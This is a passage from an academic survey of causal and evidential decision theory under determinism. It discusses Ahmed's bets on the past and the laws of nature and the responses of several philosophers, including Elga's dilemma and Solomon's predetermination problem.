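| L is true and she denies it | 0, because L would be false | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

The last row assumes that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. There could be exceptions, but in those cases the two acts would have the same result. So denying L never turns out worse than endorsing it, and it turns out better if L is false.

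Suppose that she is 90 per cent confident that she will endorse L, and that she treats this as independent of whether L is true. Her credence in the first row is then 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and her credence in the last row is 0.05. The counterfactual version of CDT gives these values:

- Endorsing L: 0.855
- Denying L: 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905

The difference is always equal to her credence that L is false. Better evidence for L can shrink this difference to nothing, but it can never make endorsing L the better option. Williamson and Sandgren set out the argument in general terms:

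1. "If I endorsed L, I would be right" entails "If I denied L, I would be right."
2. So she should be at least as confident of the second statement as of the first.
3. On CDT, the value of each act is her credence that she would be right if she did it.
4. So CDT permits her to deny L.

They call L "modally fragile" because, on Lewis's account, L would have been false if she had acted otherwise. They assume that she has no power over the laws of physics. But in the calculation, L varies with her act, as if she had that power.

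Schwarz, in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines how someone who followed this advice would defend it to a colleague. She would have to admit that she believes L but has just denied it. Her excuse would be that L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she would have said something false either way. She could add that any colleagues who endorsed L should be grateful to her, since they would have been wrong if she had joined them.

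Schwarz traces both cases to one difficulty. Causal decision theorists want to hold fixed whatever is outside the agent's control, including the past and the laws. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together entail what the agent does, so nobody can hold both fixed and still vary the act. Lewis's account holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary. This works out badly for the scientist, because her payoff depends on the laws, and for Suzie, because hers depends on what the past necessitates under the laws that her supposed act would break.

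Ahmed argued in 2013 that the law bet affects every version of CDT at the time, and that CDT could avoid the problem only through a change that entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world. Several philosophers have since looked for another solution. Williamson and Sandgren, for example, would keep the natural calculation by letting the scientist consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same but she acts differently.

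### Objections that Ahmed considers

One objection is that Suzie's table is misleading because, if she is certain of determinism, she should delete the two cells that cannot happen. She is then choosing between −1 and 1, and any causal decision theorist can tell her to leave her arm down. Ahmed replies that a causal decision theorist isn't entitled to delete them. Before Suzie decides, she has some nonzero credence that P is true and that she will leave her arm down. Because her act can't affect P, she must have the same credence that P would be true if she raised her arm, and this credence is the weight on winning $10.

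The reply is correct about the versions of CDT that Ahmed attacks. It doesn't show that every decision theory that gives causation a role must include the two cells. Kment's theory leaves them out, as does one that Sandgren and Williamson developed elsewhere.

Another objection is that Suzie does influence P. On the agency theory of causation, which Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended, a cause is roughly something an agent could use to control its effect. If P is correlated with leaving her arm down even when she chooses freely, then her act is a cause of P. Her credence in P should be 0 supposing she raises her arm and 1 supposing she doesn't, so CDT assigns these options values of −1 and 1 respectively.

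Ahmed could accept that an agency theory implies backwards causation in a few strange quantum experiments. But to rescue CDT, the theory would have to imply that in a deterministic world every human act influences all the past events that determined it. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation. He doesn't insist on this, though, and anyone who accepts the consequence can read his argument as showing that if CDT is true, everything people do influences the distant past.

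One could say something similar about the scientist. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) reports that Adam Bales has some sympathy for the idea that our choices influence which laws hold, given a "Humean" view of laws. On this view, laws only summarise the regularities in what happens, which includes what the scientist does. Elga finds little independent appeal in the resulting claim that the scientist may deny a theory her evidence supports.

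A third response accepts that CDT favours a certain loss but denies that this is new, since two-boxers are also certain to end up with less than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem with an infallible oracle. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even then, whereas everyone he asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", wanted to leave the arm down. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that their theory agreed. He adds that belief in soft determinism is quite ordinary, whereas only a "space cadet" (Richard Jeffrey's term) would believe in an infallible oracle, so a theory that fails in the oracle case may do little damage.

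Finally, a causal decision theorist could deny that Suzie faces a real choice. If the past and the laws determine her act, she isn't free in the sense that a real choice requires, so CDT doesn't apply to her situation. On this view, the case refutes soft determinism but not CDT.

Ahmed's first reply is a version without determinism. Suppose the laws involve chance, and Q is a proposition about the distant past. If Suzie leaves her arm down, Q is 80 per cent likely to be true. If she raises it, Q is only 20 per cent likely. The payoffs are:

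| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | 3 | −1 |
| Leaves it down | 1 | −3 |

On EDT, raising her arm is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, and leaving it down is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. On CDT, raising is better by 2 whatever her credence in Q. Ahmed concludes that CDT still favours betting against what the laws make likely.

This version lacks what made the original case distinctive, because all four cells can now happen. Q is related to Suzie's act much as a fairly reliable prediction would be. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can raise her arm here for the same reason, without counting any payoff that she knows nobody receives.

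His other reply is stronger. If CDT doesn't apply to people whose acts are determined, then any evidence for determinism is also evidence that CDT doesn't apply to us. But people whose acts are determined still have to decide what to do, and decision theory is supposed to help them. EDT applies to them without difficulty. Some other ways to deny that Suzie's choice is genuine, including one that Joyce has explored, depend on how a decision model must represent causes, not on whether she is free.

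### Is Suzie's bet another Newcomb's problem?

Ahmed returned to both cases in chapter 5 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz accepts Ahmed's verdict on the law bet but not on the bet on the past. To compare the two bets, he reduces the bet on the past to two desires. An agent strongly wants the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with a certain system of laws, to entail that she will lower her hand. She also rather likes raising her hand.

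Schwarz thinks this looks like Newcomb's problem. The ancient state of the world is in effect a prediction that she will lower her hand. It would be good news if that prediction had been made, but she cannot now affect whether it was. She controls only whether she gets the small pleasure of raising her hand, so he is inclined to think she should raise it, though he admits that his intuition is weak.

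Schwarz suspects that the way Ahmed tells the story makes his verdict seem more obvious than it is. Ahmed first introduces P as the claim that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take the second bet. Schwarz points out that this may mean little more than that she will take that bet, and not by chance. If so, she can make P false by taking the other bet, and CDT recommends leaving her arm down after all.

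Ahmed's more precise wording refers to the laws of "the actual world", which Schwarz thinks creates another ambiguity. He illustrates it with bets on the claim that everything is just as it actually is. A bet on this claim wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. A bet against it wins $10 if it is false and loses $1 if it is true. The claim seems trivially true, so betting on it seems safe. But if you expect to bet on the claim and were to bet against it instead, your bet would be different from how it actually is, so you would win $10. CDT then appears to recommend betting against a logical truth.

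On one reading, the sentence is true in every world, since each world is just as it is. On the other, it picks out this particular world and is false in all others. People judge the bet on the first reading, while the calculation uses the second. Schwarz thinks the same confusion arises with P. On the first reading, P is true if the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that Suzie leaves her arm down, which is something she controls. To avoid the confusion, he would replace P with a list of possible states of the world 10,000 years ago.

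Ahmed addresses this explicitly, saying that when Suzie considers other worlds, she should judge P by the laws of the actual one. This clarifies which bet he means, but it doesn't show that people have that bet in mind when they say she should leave her arm down.

The payment raises a similar problem. Suzie's friend has to find out whether P is true, and the obvious way is to watch her arm. But then the payoff depends on her arm, which she controls, and CDT recommends leaving it down. *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, the 2014 version of Ahmed's paper, includes a section on the payment mechanism. Schwarz reports that Ahmed responds by dropping the bookmaker and supposing that the agent cares directly about the ancient state of the world. That removes the problem but weakens Ahmed's evidence from seminars and pubs, because the people he asked were thinking about bets for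 money.

Schwarz finds the law bet much harder to dismiss. The scientist has good evidence for L and wants to tell the truth, so surely she should endorse it. Schwarz would rather not defend CDT by letting the past vary with the choice. If lowering the hand in the bet on the past is right because the ancient state would then have been the desired one, we are crediting the act with something it doesn't cause.

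*Decision-making under determinism* also describes a case that troubles EDT. The scientist has strong evidence for L and for E, a claim about the early universe. Together, L and E entail that she will answer "yes" when someone asks whether both are true. Intuitively, she should answer "yes", since that is what her evidence supports. But if she answers "no", L and E can't both be true, so "no" is certain to be correct, while "yes" is only very likely to be. Under both EDT and CDT, an agent who cares only about being right should therefore answer "no".

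The intuition is less secure here than in the law bet, because by answering "no" the scientist would give conclusive evidence against the pair of claims she is denying, whereas denying L alone gives her no evidence against L. Still, the case suggests that EDT's success with Ahmed's two bets doesn't extend to every bet on what determines the agent's choice. Schwarz later holds, tentatively, that there may be no fact about what the agent should do in either of Ahmed's cases, because supposing an act may not be well defined when the outcome depends on the facts that determine the act.

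## Whether the past should vary with the choice

Suppose Suzie leaves her arm down. To judge whether she chose well, we need to know what would have happened if she had raised it, and determinism makes this hard to say. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, sets out the difficulty as an argument about someone who didn't blink a moment ago:

1. If she had blinked, the state of the world in the distant past would have been the same.
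2. If she had blinked, the laws of nature would still have been true.
3. If several things would have been true had she blinked, then anything they jointly entail would have been true as well.
4. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws jointly entail everything that happens, including that she didn't blink.
5. So if determinism is true and she had blinked, she wouldn't have blinked.

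Some philosophers might accept the conclusion on the grounds that all talk of alternatives presupposes that determinism is false. Dorr replies that people reason easily about simple deterministic worlds. Given a description of how some dominoes are arranged, for example, they can work out which ones would ring a bell if they fell. Accepting the conclusion would not help CDT either, because every option would then have the same value, as Gallow points out in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*.

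David Lewis gives up premise 2, Dorr gives up premise 1, and Gallow gives up premise 3. On a fourth approach, what stays fixed depends on the context. When combined with CDT, these views differ on which pasts the agent considers and how the agent should respond to Ahmed's bets.

### A broken law or a different past

Because Lewis's account holds the past fixed until the small miracle, Suzie weighs each act against every past she considers possible, including pasts that rule out the act. CDT combined with this account therefore recommends that she raise her arm and permits the scientist to deny L.

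Lewis had good reasons for keeping the past fixed. People rely on past facts when they think about alternatives. "If John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months" is true only if we keep John's actual record fixed. Lewis also doubted that a world obeying our laws could differ only slightly from ours for long, because small differences tend to grow into large ones.

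Lewis's account has odd consequences. In one of Dorr's examples, Frank has spent his career defending a true deterministic law, and Nancy thinks the law has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern during their debate, the law would have had an exception, so Nancy would have been right and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake.

Dorr prefers to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On this view, if Suzie had raised her arm, history would have been different all the way back, but only very slightly until shortly before she raised it. Dorr answers Lewis's doubt by pointing out that our best deterministic theories are continuous. If the past is finite, a world that starts in a state close enough to the actual one will stay as close to actual history as we like, for as long as we like. John's breakfast record would be the same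 in a world that differed only microscopically.

This account pairs each act only with pasts that lead to it. Suppose Suzie leaves her arm down. In the closest world where she raises it, yesterday was slightly different, and the actual laws lead from there to her raising it. P is false in that world, so she loses $1. CDT therefore values raising her arm at −1 and leaving it down at 1. In the law bet, supposing a different act never changes whether L is true, so the natural calculation still applies and the scientist should endorse L. CDT can still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the oracle's prediction is part of the large-scale history that stays the same.

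Kment describes a revised bet that defeats this combination. The stakes are the same, but Suzie now bets on P2, the proposition that the laws of nature and the *actual* state of the universe at noon yesterday together necessitate that she doesn't raise her arm.

Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows that P2 is true if and only if she leaves her arm down. She is therefore certain to lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she leaves it down. But on Dorr's account, the laws are the same in every world she considers when she supposes an act. P2 combines those laws with yesterday's actual state, even in worlds where yesterday was different, so supposing a different act never changes whether P2 is true. Raising her arm is again $9 better whatever her credence in P2, so under CDT she should raise it.

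The original bet targets Lewis's account, which lets the laws vary with the choice, so it depends on what the actual laws necessitate. Dorr's account lets the past vary instead, so the revised bet depends on what yesterday's actual state necessitates.

Schwarz's complaint about the word "actual" in the original bet also applies to P2, since people who want Suzie to leave her arm down may have a simpler claim in mind. Gallow has an example without that problem. An agent is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the initial conditions of the universe were c. She chooses between two bets:

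| | The initial conditions were c | The initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10 | 0 |
| Bet B | 1 | 11 |

Gallow describes an agent offered two bets on the initial conditions of the universe. Bet A is certain to win her $10 and bet B is certain to win her $1. Suppose the initial conditions would have been different if she had chosen differently. Then she thinks that B would have won $11 if she takes A, and that A would have won nothing if she takes B. B looks better by $1 in either case, so CDT recommends it. The example is far-fetched because nobody knows the exact initial conditions of the universe, but its wording is clear. Gallow also gives a version for Lewis's account, in which the bets depend on whether a miracle ever occurs, and the same reasoning recommends betting on a miracle to someone who is certain there are none.

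### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow thinks the counterfactuals relevant to choice hold fixed everything the supposed act doesn't causally influence. An agent's choice of bet influences neither the early universe nor the laws. So if she had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same and no law would have been broken. CDT then recommends bet A in both versions.

Gallow's theory has to reject premise 3. The same initial conditions and unbroken laws jointly entail that she makes the same choice, but Gallow has to deny that she would have made it. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes the theory as interventionist, and it does resemble the treatment of Billie's button, which set the button directly in the model, left her upbringing unchanged and recalculated only the effects.

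Dorr thinks rejecting premise 3 would be worse than rejecting either of the others. The general principle behind it is awkward for some impossible suppositions, such as "if I were a poached egg", and for some infinite collections of propositions. But it is possible for someone to blink, and the past and the laws needn't form an infinite collection. Rejecting the premise also creates a practical problem, because planning often involves drawing a conclusion from several things that would be true if one acted.

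It isn't clear that Gallow's approach helps Suzie. The agent in Gallow's example knows what the past was like, whereas Suzie is uncertain about it. If we hold each candidate past fixed, she still gets $10 for raising her arm if the past necessitates leaving it down, so raising it still dominates. The approach therefore seems to get the law bet right without changing CDT's advice in Ahmed's original bet on the past. Someone who regards that bet as another Newcomb problem, as Schwarz is inclined to, may be happy with this result.

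### Letting the context decide what stays fixed

McNamara argues in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that Lewis's account fails because what people hold fixed depends on the context. Suppose you decline a bet on a coin that is spinning in the air, and it lands heads. "If you had accepted, you would have won" seems true, although the coin landed after you declined. We hold the landing fixed because your answer had no effect on it. We wouldn't hold it fixed if we were asking what would have happened with a different coin.

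On McNamara's theory, a decision raises a question about the background factors that, together with the agent's act, determine the outcome. When the agent supposes an act, she keeps the answer to this question fixed. The question must meet two conditions:

- the agent's act has no causal influence on the answer; and
- every possible answer is compatible with every option.

An example from Joyce shows why the first condition is needed. A man offers to "protect" your parked car for $10. People who refuse always return to a smashed windscreen, which costs $100 to repair. If you held fixed whether the windscreen gets smashed, refusing would look $10 better either way. But refusing causes the damage, so the calculation should hold fixed something else, such as whether the man is a villain.

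In the law bet, the question is whether L is true. The value of endorsing L then equals the scientist's credence in L, and she should endorse it. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money is in the opaque box, and the player should take both boxes.

The bet on the past raises two competing questions. In McNamara's version, Suzie is almost certain of L, and the bet concerns only a state of the world in the distant past. If the past was of an "arm-down" kind, then together with L it determines that she leaves her arm down. If it was of an "arm-up" kind, then together with L it determines that she raises it. One question is which kind of past is actual. But the payoffs can also be set out according to whether L is true:

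| | L is true | L is false, arm-down past | L is false, arm-up past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Leaves it down | 1 | 1 | −10 |

Suzie can't hold both answers fixed, because an arm-down past together with L rules out raising her arm, which violates the second condition. McNamara therefore holds neither fixed. When Suzie supposes that she raises her arm, she considers all the epistemically possible worlds where she raises it, weighted by her credence in them. This gives the same result as EDT.

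Suppose, with invented numbers, that her credence in L is 0.95 whichever act she chooses, and that if L is false, the two kinds of past are equally likely. Then in 95 per cent of the cases where she raises her arm, L is true and she loses $1. In 2.5 per cent she wins $10, and in the other 2.5 per cent she loses $1. Raising her arm is worth −0.95 + 0.25 − 0.025 = −0.725. By the same method, leaving it down is worth 0.725.

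The theory gives intuitive verdicts in all three problems, but these depend on which questions the agent treats as having fixed answers. The answer to "Was the oracle right?" also settles the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, and a player who held it fixed would take one box if she trusted the oracle. McNamara replies that the player's act does influence whether the oracle is right, since in a genuine Newcomb's problem she believes she could make the prediction wrong. Nobody can make a law of nature false, so the difference between the cases is principled. Elga suggests that a context-dependent rule is worth exploring but warns that it isn't obvious how to state one in general, especially for decisions that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

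### Choosing between whole histories

Ahmed proposes a more radical alternative. He thinks agents choose between worlds that differ in the unknown causes of the choice as well as in its effects. When Suzie decides whether to raise her arm or leave it down, she should consider, for each option, pasts that would lead her to choose it. McNamara notes that Ahmed defends EDT and thinks his cases support it.

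Only the parts of the past that Suzie is uncertain about can vary with the act she supposes. If she is certain that it rained yesterday, it rained in every world she considers, whichever one she supposes.

Ahmed and Dorr both pair each act with pasts that lead to it. But Dorr starts from the actual world and changes as little as possible, so the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem can stay the same whichever act the player chooses. Under evidential decision theory, the contents vary with the act, so the player should take one box.

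Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, supports something close to Ahmed's picture with an example in which you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away and give you both the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

Suppose you are 99 per cent confident that your copy will take the thousand. You can't influence what it does, so CDT gives these values:

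- Taking the thousand: 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000
- Sending the million: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Taking the thousand is better by 1,000 whatever your credence is. But barring a malfunction, you and your copy will do the same thing, so you will each end up with a million if you send it and a thousand if you don't. If you send the million, you should therefore expect about a million, not the 10,000 in the calculation. EDT uses the right expectations and recommends sending the million.

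Carlsmith thinks that you control what your copy does. If you want some words to appear on its whiteboard, you can write them on your own. He extends this to the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and you choose on Friday. Your state on Monday and the program that runs from then on already determine what you will do. By van Inwagen's reasoning, you therefore can't choose otherwise. Carlsmith argues in the opposite direction that, since you are free to choose, you can in a sense choose what your Monday state and the program lead to. You decide what will always have been true, but you can't change it from one thing to another, the way you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice.

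He suggests that, after choosing, you run an old, untouched copy of your Monday state to see whether it makes the same choice. It will, but this shows only that the two choices always match. They would also match if your Monday state caused both, which is how a causal decision theorist would explain the match. But the case against CDT doesn't need the stronger claim about control, because CDT gives weight to outcomes in which you and your copy act differently, and you know that these can't happen.

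Carlsmith thinks the argument still works if the copying is slightly imperfect or the environment is somewhat random, because your choice and your copy's would still be strongly correlated. But then all four outcomes are possible, as they are with a 99 per cent reliable oracle, and a two-boxer can take the thousand without relying on an impossible outcome, so the imperfect case needs a separate argument. Carlsmith isn't fully satisfied with EDT either. He suspects that attractive versions of it will have agents follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to before learning some of what they now know.

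Functional decision theory developed from Soares and Fallenstein's proposal to vary the output of an algorithm. An agent using it asks what would happen if her decision algorithm produced one output or another. Anything that depends on that output varies with it, including her own act, the act of a copy running the same algorithm, and a prediction based on a model of the algorithm. So she sends the million to her copy, and takes one box if the oracle predicted her choice by modelling her algorithm.

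Functional decision theory lets the past vary only where it depends on the output of the agent's algorithm, as the oracle's prediction does. This differs from conditioning on her act. In the kitten example, whether she is infected doesn't depend on her algorithm's output, so according to functional decision theory and CDT, but not EDT, she should stroke the kitten.

In the case of the copies, the agent's Monday state and the program can even stay the same while the output they lead to varies. Since a deterministic program has only one possible output for a given input, this means supposing something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein leave open what else should change under such a supposition, and the answer matters for Suzie. If supposing that her algorithm outputs "raise" also changes what yesterday's state necessitates, then P is false on that supposition and she should leave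 her arm down. If P stays as it is, she should raise it.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga proves that a very large class of theories, which he calls "suppositional," can't both endorse well-supported laws and treat the bet on the past like Newcomb's problem. A suppositional theory values each option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent chooses it. It can use any rule for supposing an act, provided that the result obeys the laws of probability and gives the act a probability of 1. EDT is suppositional, and so are the versions of CDT that Lewis and Joyce proposed.

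The proof uses one agent with a single set of credences and two sets of values. The agent is the scientist, who thinks L is more likely than not. Her options are to raise her hand or keep it down. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with L, entails that she raises her hand. She is certain that she has no influence on L or on the state of the world in 1900.

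In the law bet, she endorses L by raising her hand and denies L by keeping it down. In the other case, which Elga calls "Newcomb on the past", she gains M if H is true and T if she keeps her hand down. M corresponds to the million dollars in Newcomb's problem and T to the thousand. Elga thinks causal decision theorists are under pressure to say that she should endorse L in the law bet and keep her hand down in Newcomb on the past.

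Write her probabilities on each supposition as follows:

| | H and L | H, but not L | L, but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because H and L together entail that she raises her hand, and L without H entails that she keeps it down. The proof then has three steps:

1. Endorsing L is worth a, and denying it is worth d + f. If she should endorse L, then a > d + f.
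2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. If she should keep it down however small T is compared with M, then a + b ≤ d, so a ≤ d − b.
3. Together, these give d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0. But probabilities can't be negative.

Elga also shows that no suppositional theory can keep her credences in both H and L fixed. If L has the same probability on either supposition, then a = e. If H does too, then a + b = d. The second row of the table adds up to 1, so 2a + b + f = 1, and a can't be more than one half. But a would then be her credence in L, which is more than one half.

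A causal decision theorist therefore has to give something up. CDT combined with Lewis's account does not endorse L. EDT, Dorr's account, McNamara's theory and Kment's theory do not give the verdict in Newcomb on the past. Kment's theory evaluates each option on the assumption that the facts outside the agent's influence permit it. Gallow's approach drops the requirement that supposition follow the usual rules. Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory also gives both verdicts without being suppositional, but Elga notes a proposed counterexample to it. He thinks each response is viable but has drawbacks, and he doesn't choose between them.

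### Changing one's credences along the way

Fusco replies in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that the proof assumes too much about credences. The scientist starts with the same credences in both cases, but a follower of CDT may revise her act credences as she deliberates, as the traveller in Damascus does, and different prizes can lead her to revise them in different directions.

Fusco illustrates this with an agent who lives in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the agent would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the agent would go. The agent is 75 per cent confident that she will stay, and so about as confident that the money is in Hoboken. Staying is then worth about $7.50 and going about $3.75. On Skyrms's theory of deliberation, the agent becomes more confident that she will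 stay, which makes staying look better still, until she is certain that she will stay.

In a second problem, another predictor put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted that the agent would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. This is a Newcomb problem. Going to Secaucus is better by $5 whatever the agent's credences are, so she becomes certain that she will go. She starts both problems with the same credences but ends with different ones and makes different choices.

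Fusco says the same of the scientist. In the law bet, the scientist's credences can move towards raising her hand, and so towards H. In Newcomb on the past, they move the other way. By the time she acts, her credences differ between the two cases, so the proof doesn't rule out one agent making both choices. If she faces both at once, her payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each. Unless T is larger than the prize for being right about L, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, so CDT's commitment to two-boxing doesn't apply.

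Fusco's version of CDT is more permissive than Skyrms's. It allows any option that looks at least as good as the others when the agent is nearly certain to choose it. In the first New Jersey problem, going to Secaucus looks worse at first, but it looks better once the agent's credence in going is above 40 per cent, so she may choose it.

Fusco connects this with Joyce's view that if L is true, the scientist isn't really facing a decision, because one of her options is impossible and she doesn't know which. Fusco suggests that an agent who can raise her confidence in either option at will can choose which option she justifiably believes to be impossible.

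Fusco is right that equal credences at the start needn't stay equal. But this doesn't rescue the law bet, because the difficulty there arises whatever the scientist's credences are. Fusco accepts that supposing an act should leave her credence unchanged in anything she is certain the act doesn't influence, and H is such a proposition. She also accepts the zeros in Elga's table. These two commitments lead to the following argument:

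1. On the supposition that the scientist raises her hand, L is true only if H is true. So endorsing L is worth at most her credence in H.
2. On the supposition that she keeps it down, H is true only if L is false. So denying L is worth at least her credence in H.
3. So denying L is never worse than endorsing it.

The argument works just as well if she is already 99 per cent confident that she will raise her hand. Kment's proof of the same result for CDT with Lewis's account doesn't depend on her act credences either. So the two options tie at best. A tie would fit Fusco's wording that credences can "permissibly evolve" towards endorsing L, but Elga's premise is that the scientist *should* endorse it.

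To get that stronger result, Fusco would need a rule of supposition that lets the scientist's credence in H vary with her act, at least in the law bet. Fusco says little about how supposition works beyond these two commitments, and argues that her approach doesn't have to settle whether the past or the laws would have been different. She is right about the New Jersey problems, where the payoffs depend only on a prediction, but in the law bet the payoffs depend on the laws, so the scientist can't compare her options without settling that question.

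## Leaving out histories that rule the option out

The scientist's problem arises when she supposes an act that the past and the laws may already rule out. Lewis, Dorr and Gallow each try to say what would be true if she did it anyway. She could instead evaluate each option only against the histories that allow it.

Solomon (2021), in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, argues that causal decision theorists can't do this without giving something up. Solomon (2018), in *Decision*, a talk on the same problem, uses Suzie's choice between two bets on P, the claim that yesterday's state determined that she would leave her arm down. In this version, Suzie isn't certain of determinism, so she has three possibilities to consider:

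| | Determined to leave it down | Determined to raise it | Not determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises her arm | – | −1 | −1 |
| Leaves it down | 1 | – | −10 |

The dashes mark combinations that cannot happen. Suzie calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the value in each cell by a weight and adding the results. She can't influence what yesterday's state determined, so on CDT her credence in each column stays the same whichever act she supposes. This gives the dashed cells weights above zero. Causal decision theorists can't easily drop this rule, because it is their reason for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But no possible world contains the dashed combinations, so those cells have no value to multiply, and neither option has an expected utility. Even a one-in-a-million credence that something has predetermined her choice causes this problem.

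The problem arises only when a state that excludes an act is beyond the agent's influence, because only then does the state keep its weight when she supposes the act. Suppose instead that nothing settles Suzie's choice in advance, and she considers the state "I will leave my arm down". This state is about the act itself, but raising her arm would make it false. Its weight is therefore zero when she supposes raising her arm, and the missing value doesn't matter.

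Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, describes a similar problem using an imaginary adviser, Fred, who knows everything causally upstream of your choice. If determinism is true, Fred knows what you will choose. It then makes no sense to ask which choice would be better news to him, because one of the two values you are trying to estimate doesn't exist. Pruss concludes that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate.

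Solomon doesn't go that far, and identifies three ways out for a causal decision theorist:

- Let impossible outcomes count. The cost is getting Ahmed's bets wrong.
- Assume that the choice isn't predetermined. The cost is ignoring any evidence that it is.
- Give up the reasoning that supports two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

### Counting outcomes that cannot happen

A theory of counterfactuals can fill the blank cells. Suzie asks what would happen if she raised her arm even though yesterday's state determined that she would leave it down, and she takes the answer from a nearby world. Solomon objects that any such world contains a miracle, a different past or different laws, and that Suzie is certain it isn't the actual world. It is unclear why she should care what she would win there.

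The drawbacks of this approach are partly in dispute. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz is inclined to think Suzie should raise her arm. He regards only the law bet as a serious problem for CDT.

Williamson and Sandgren try to solve that problem with law-abiding causal decision theory. They think the scientist's dependency hypotheses should be "L is true" and "L is false", because L determines which answer is correct and she has no influence over it. On Lewis's account these don't qualify as dependency hypotheses, because L might have been false if she had answered differently. So they adopt Daniel Nolan's proposal that the closest world where someone drops a cup can be impossible. Such a world has the same past and laws as ours, which together determine that the person keeps hold of the cup, but the person still drops it.

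Without some restriction on impossible worlds, a world in which every proposition is true would make every counterfactual true. Williamson and Sandgren therefore count a world as less similar to ours the more impossibilities it contains. A world just like ours except that Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is fairly close, and the world where everything is true is very far away. With this restriction, "If I endorsed L, I would be right" is true exactly when L is true, so the value of endorsing L equals the agent's credence in L.

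Williamson and Sandgren also offer a version without impossible worlds. The scientist could take the question to be whether the *actual* world obeys L, and the answer doesn't change when she considers other worlds. This reading fails in cases that explicitly rule it out. For those cases, they add the requirement that the facts about what each act would achieve must not depend on the act. As Kment explains, they conclude that a problem that violates this requirement only looks like a genuine decision.

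None of this solves Suzie's problem, because the impossible worlds keep both the past and the laws fixed, as Gallow's theory does, so CDT still counts the $10 that she cannot win.

### Assuming that nothing predetermines the choice

In the 2018 talk, Solomon preferred to exclude predetermination from the decision. Suzie would then look only at the last column of her table, where raising her arm loses $1 and leaving it down loses $10, so she should raise it. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that her choice is predetermined, whichever act she chooses. Excluding predetermination then makes her ignore the possibility she considers most likely. She would raise her arm and be certain to lose $1, when leaving it down would give her a 95 per cent chance of winning $1.

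Solomon supports the assumption by considering a second decision, about whether to include predetermination in the first one:

1. If nothing predetermines the first decision, excluding predetermination makes the agent's probabilities more accurate.
2. If the first decision is fated, so that she will choose the same thing however she deliberates, it makes no difference what she excludes.
3. If the first decision is predetermined through her deliberation, the second must be predetermined too. She then needs a third decision about how to represent the second, and so on without end.

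Solomon says the only way to stop the regress is to assume that none of these decisions is predetermined through deliberation. Excluding predetermination is then never worse than including it. But this assumption is very close to the one the argument was supposed to support. Also, someone who already accepts another rule for predetermined choices, such as EDT, could use that rule to make the second decision.

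In a later talk, *Libertarian Decision Theory*, Solomon (2022) turns the assumption into a full decision theory. In the abstract, Solomon acknowledges the criticism that the theory sometimes requires people to bet against their evidence, and promises a "Free Will Wager" to justify doing so.

Joyce gives a related response to Ahmed in a 2016 review of his book. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, quote him as saying that an agent in a deterministic case of this kind could not have done otherwise, and so could not have done better. If every state she considers entails a single act, she is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one". Joyce thinks deliberation can still have a point under determinism. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", each of which is compatible with both acts. Suzie can't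 use such coarse states because her payoffs depend on what the past determines.

If only some of the possible states determine the act, Joyce evaluates the options using the rest. Kment tests this with a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on determinism | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Bets on indeterminism | −1,000,000 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is 99 per cent confident of determinism, whichever way she bets. Betting on it is worth 990,000, and betting on indeterminism is worth about −990,000. But if determinism would mean that she has no real decision to make, she should look only at the right-hand column and bet on indeterminism. She would then accept a 99 per cent chance of losing a million dollars for the sake of one dollar. Kment claims only that any plausible extension of Joyce's view would probably have this result. The example is still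 a serious problem for anyone who sets predetermination aside regardless of the evidence.

Sandgren and Williamson have a different objection. They find it odd that caring about whether some deterministic hypothesis is true should stop an agent from facing a decision. If a compatibilist can't excuse an ordinary choice by saying that the universe made it, she shouldn't be able to say this about a bet on the past either. They also describe a case where each possible past rules out only one of three options:

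| | Past 1, which rules out A | Past 2, which rules out B | Past 3, which rules out C |
|---|---|---|---|
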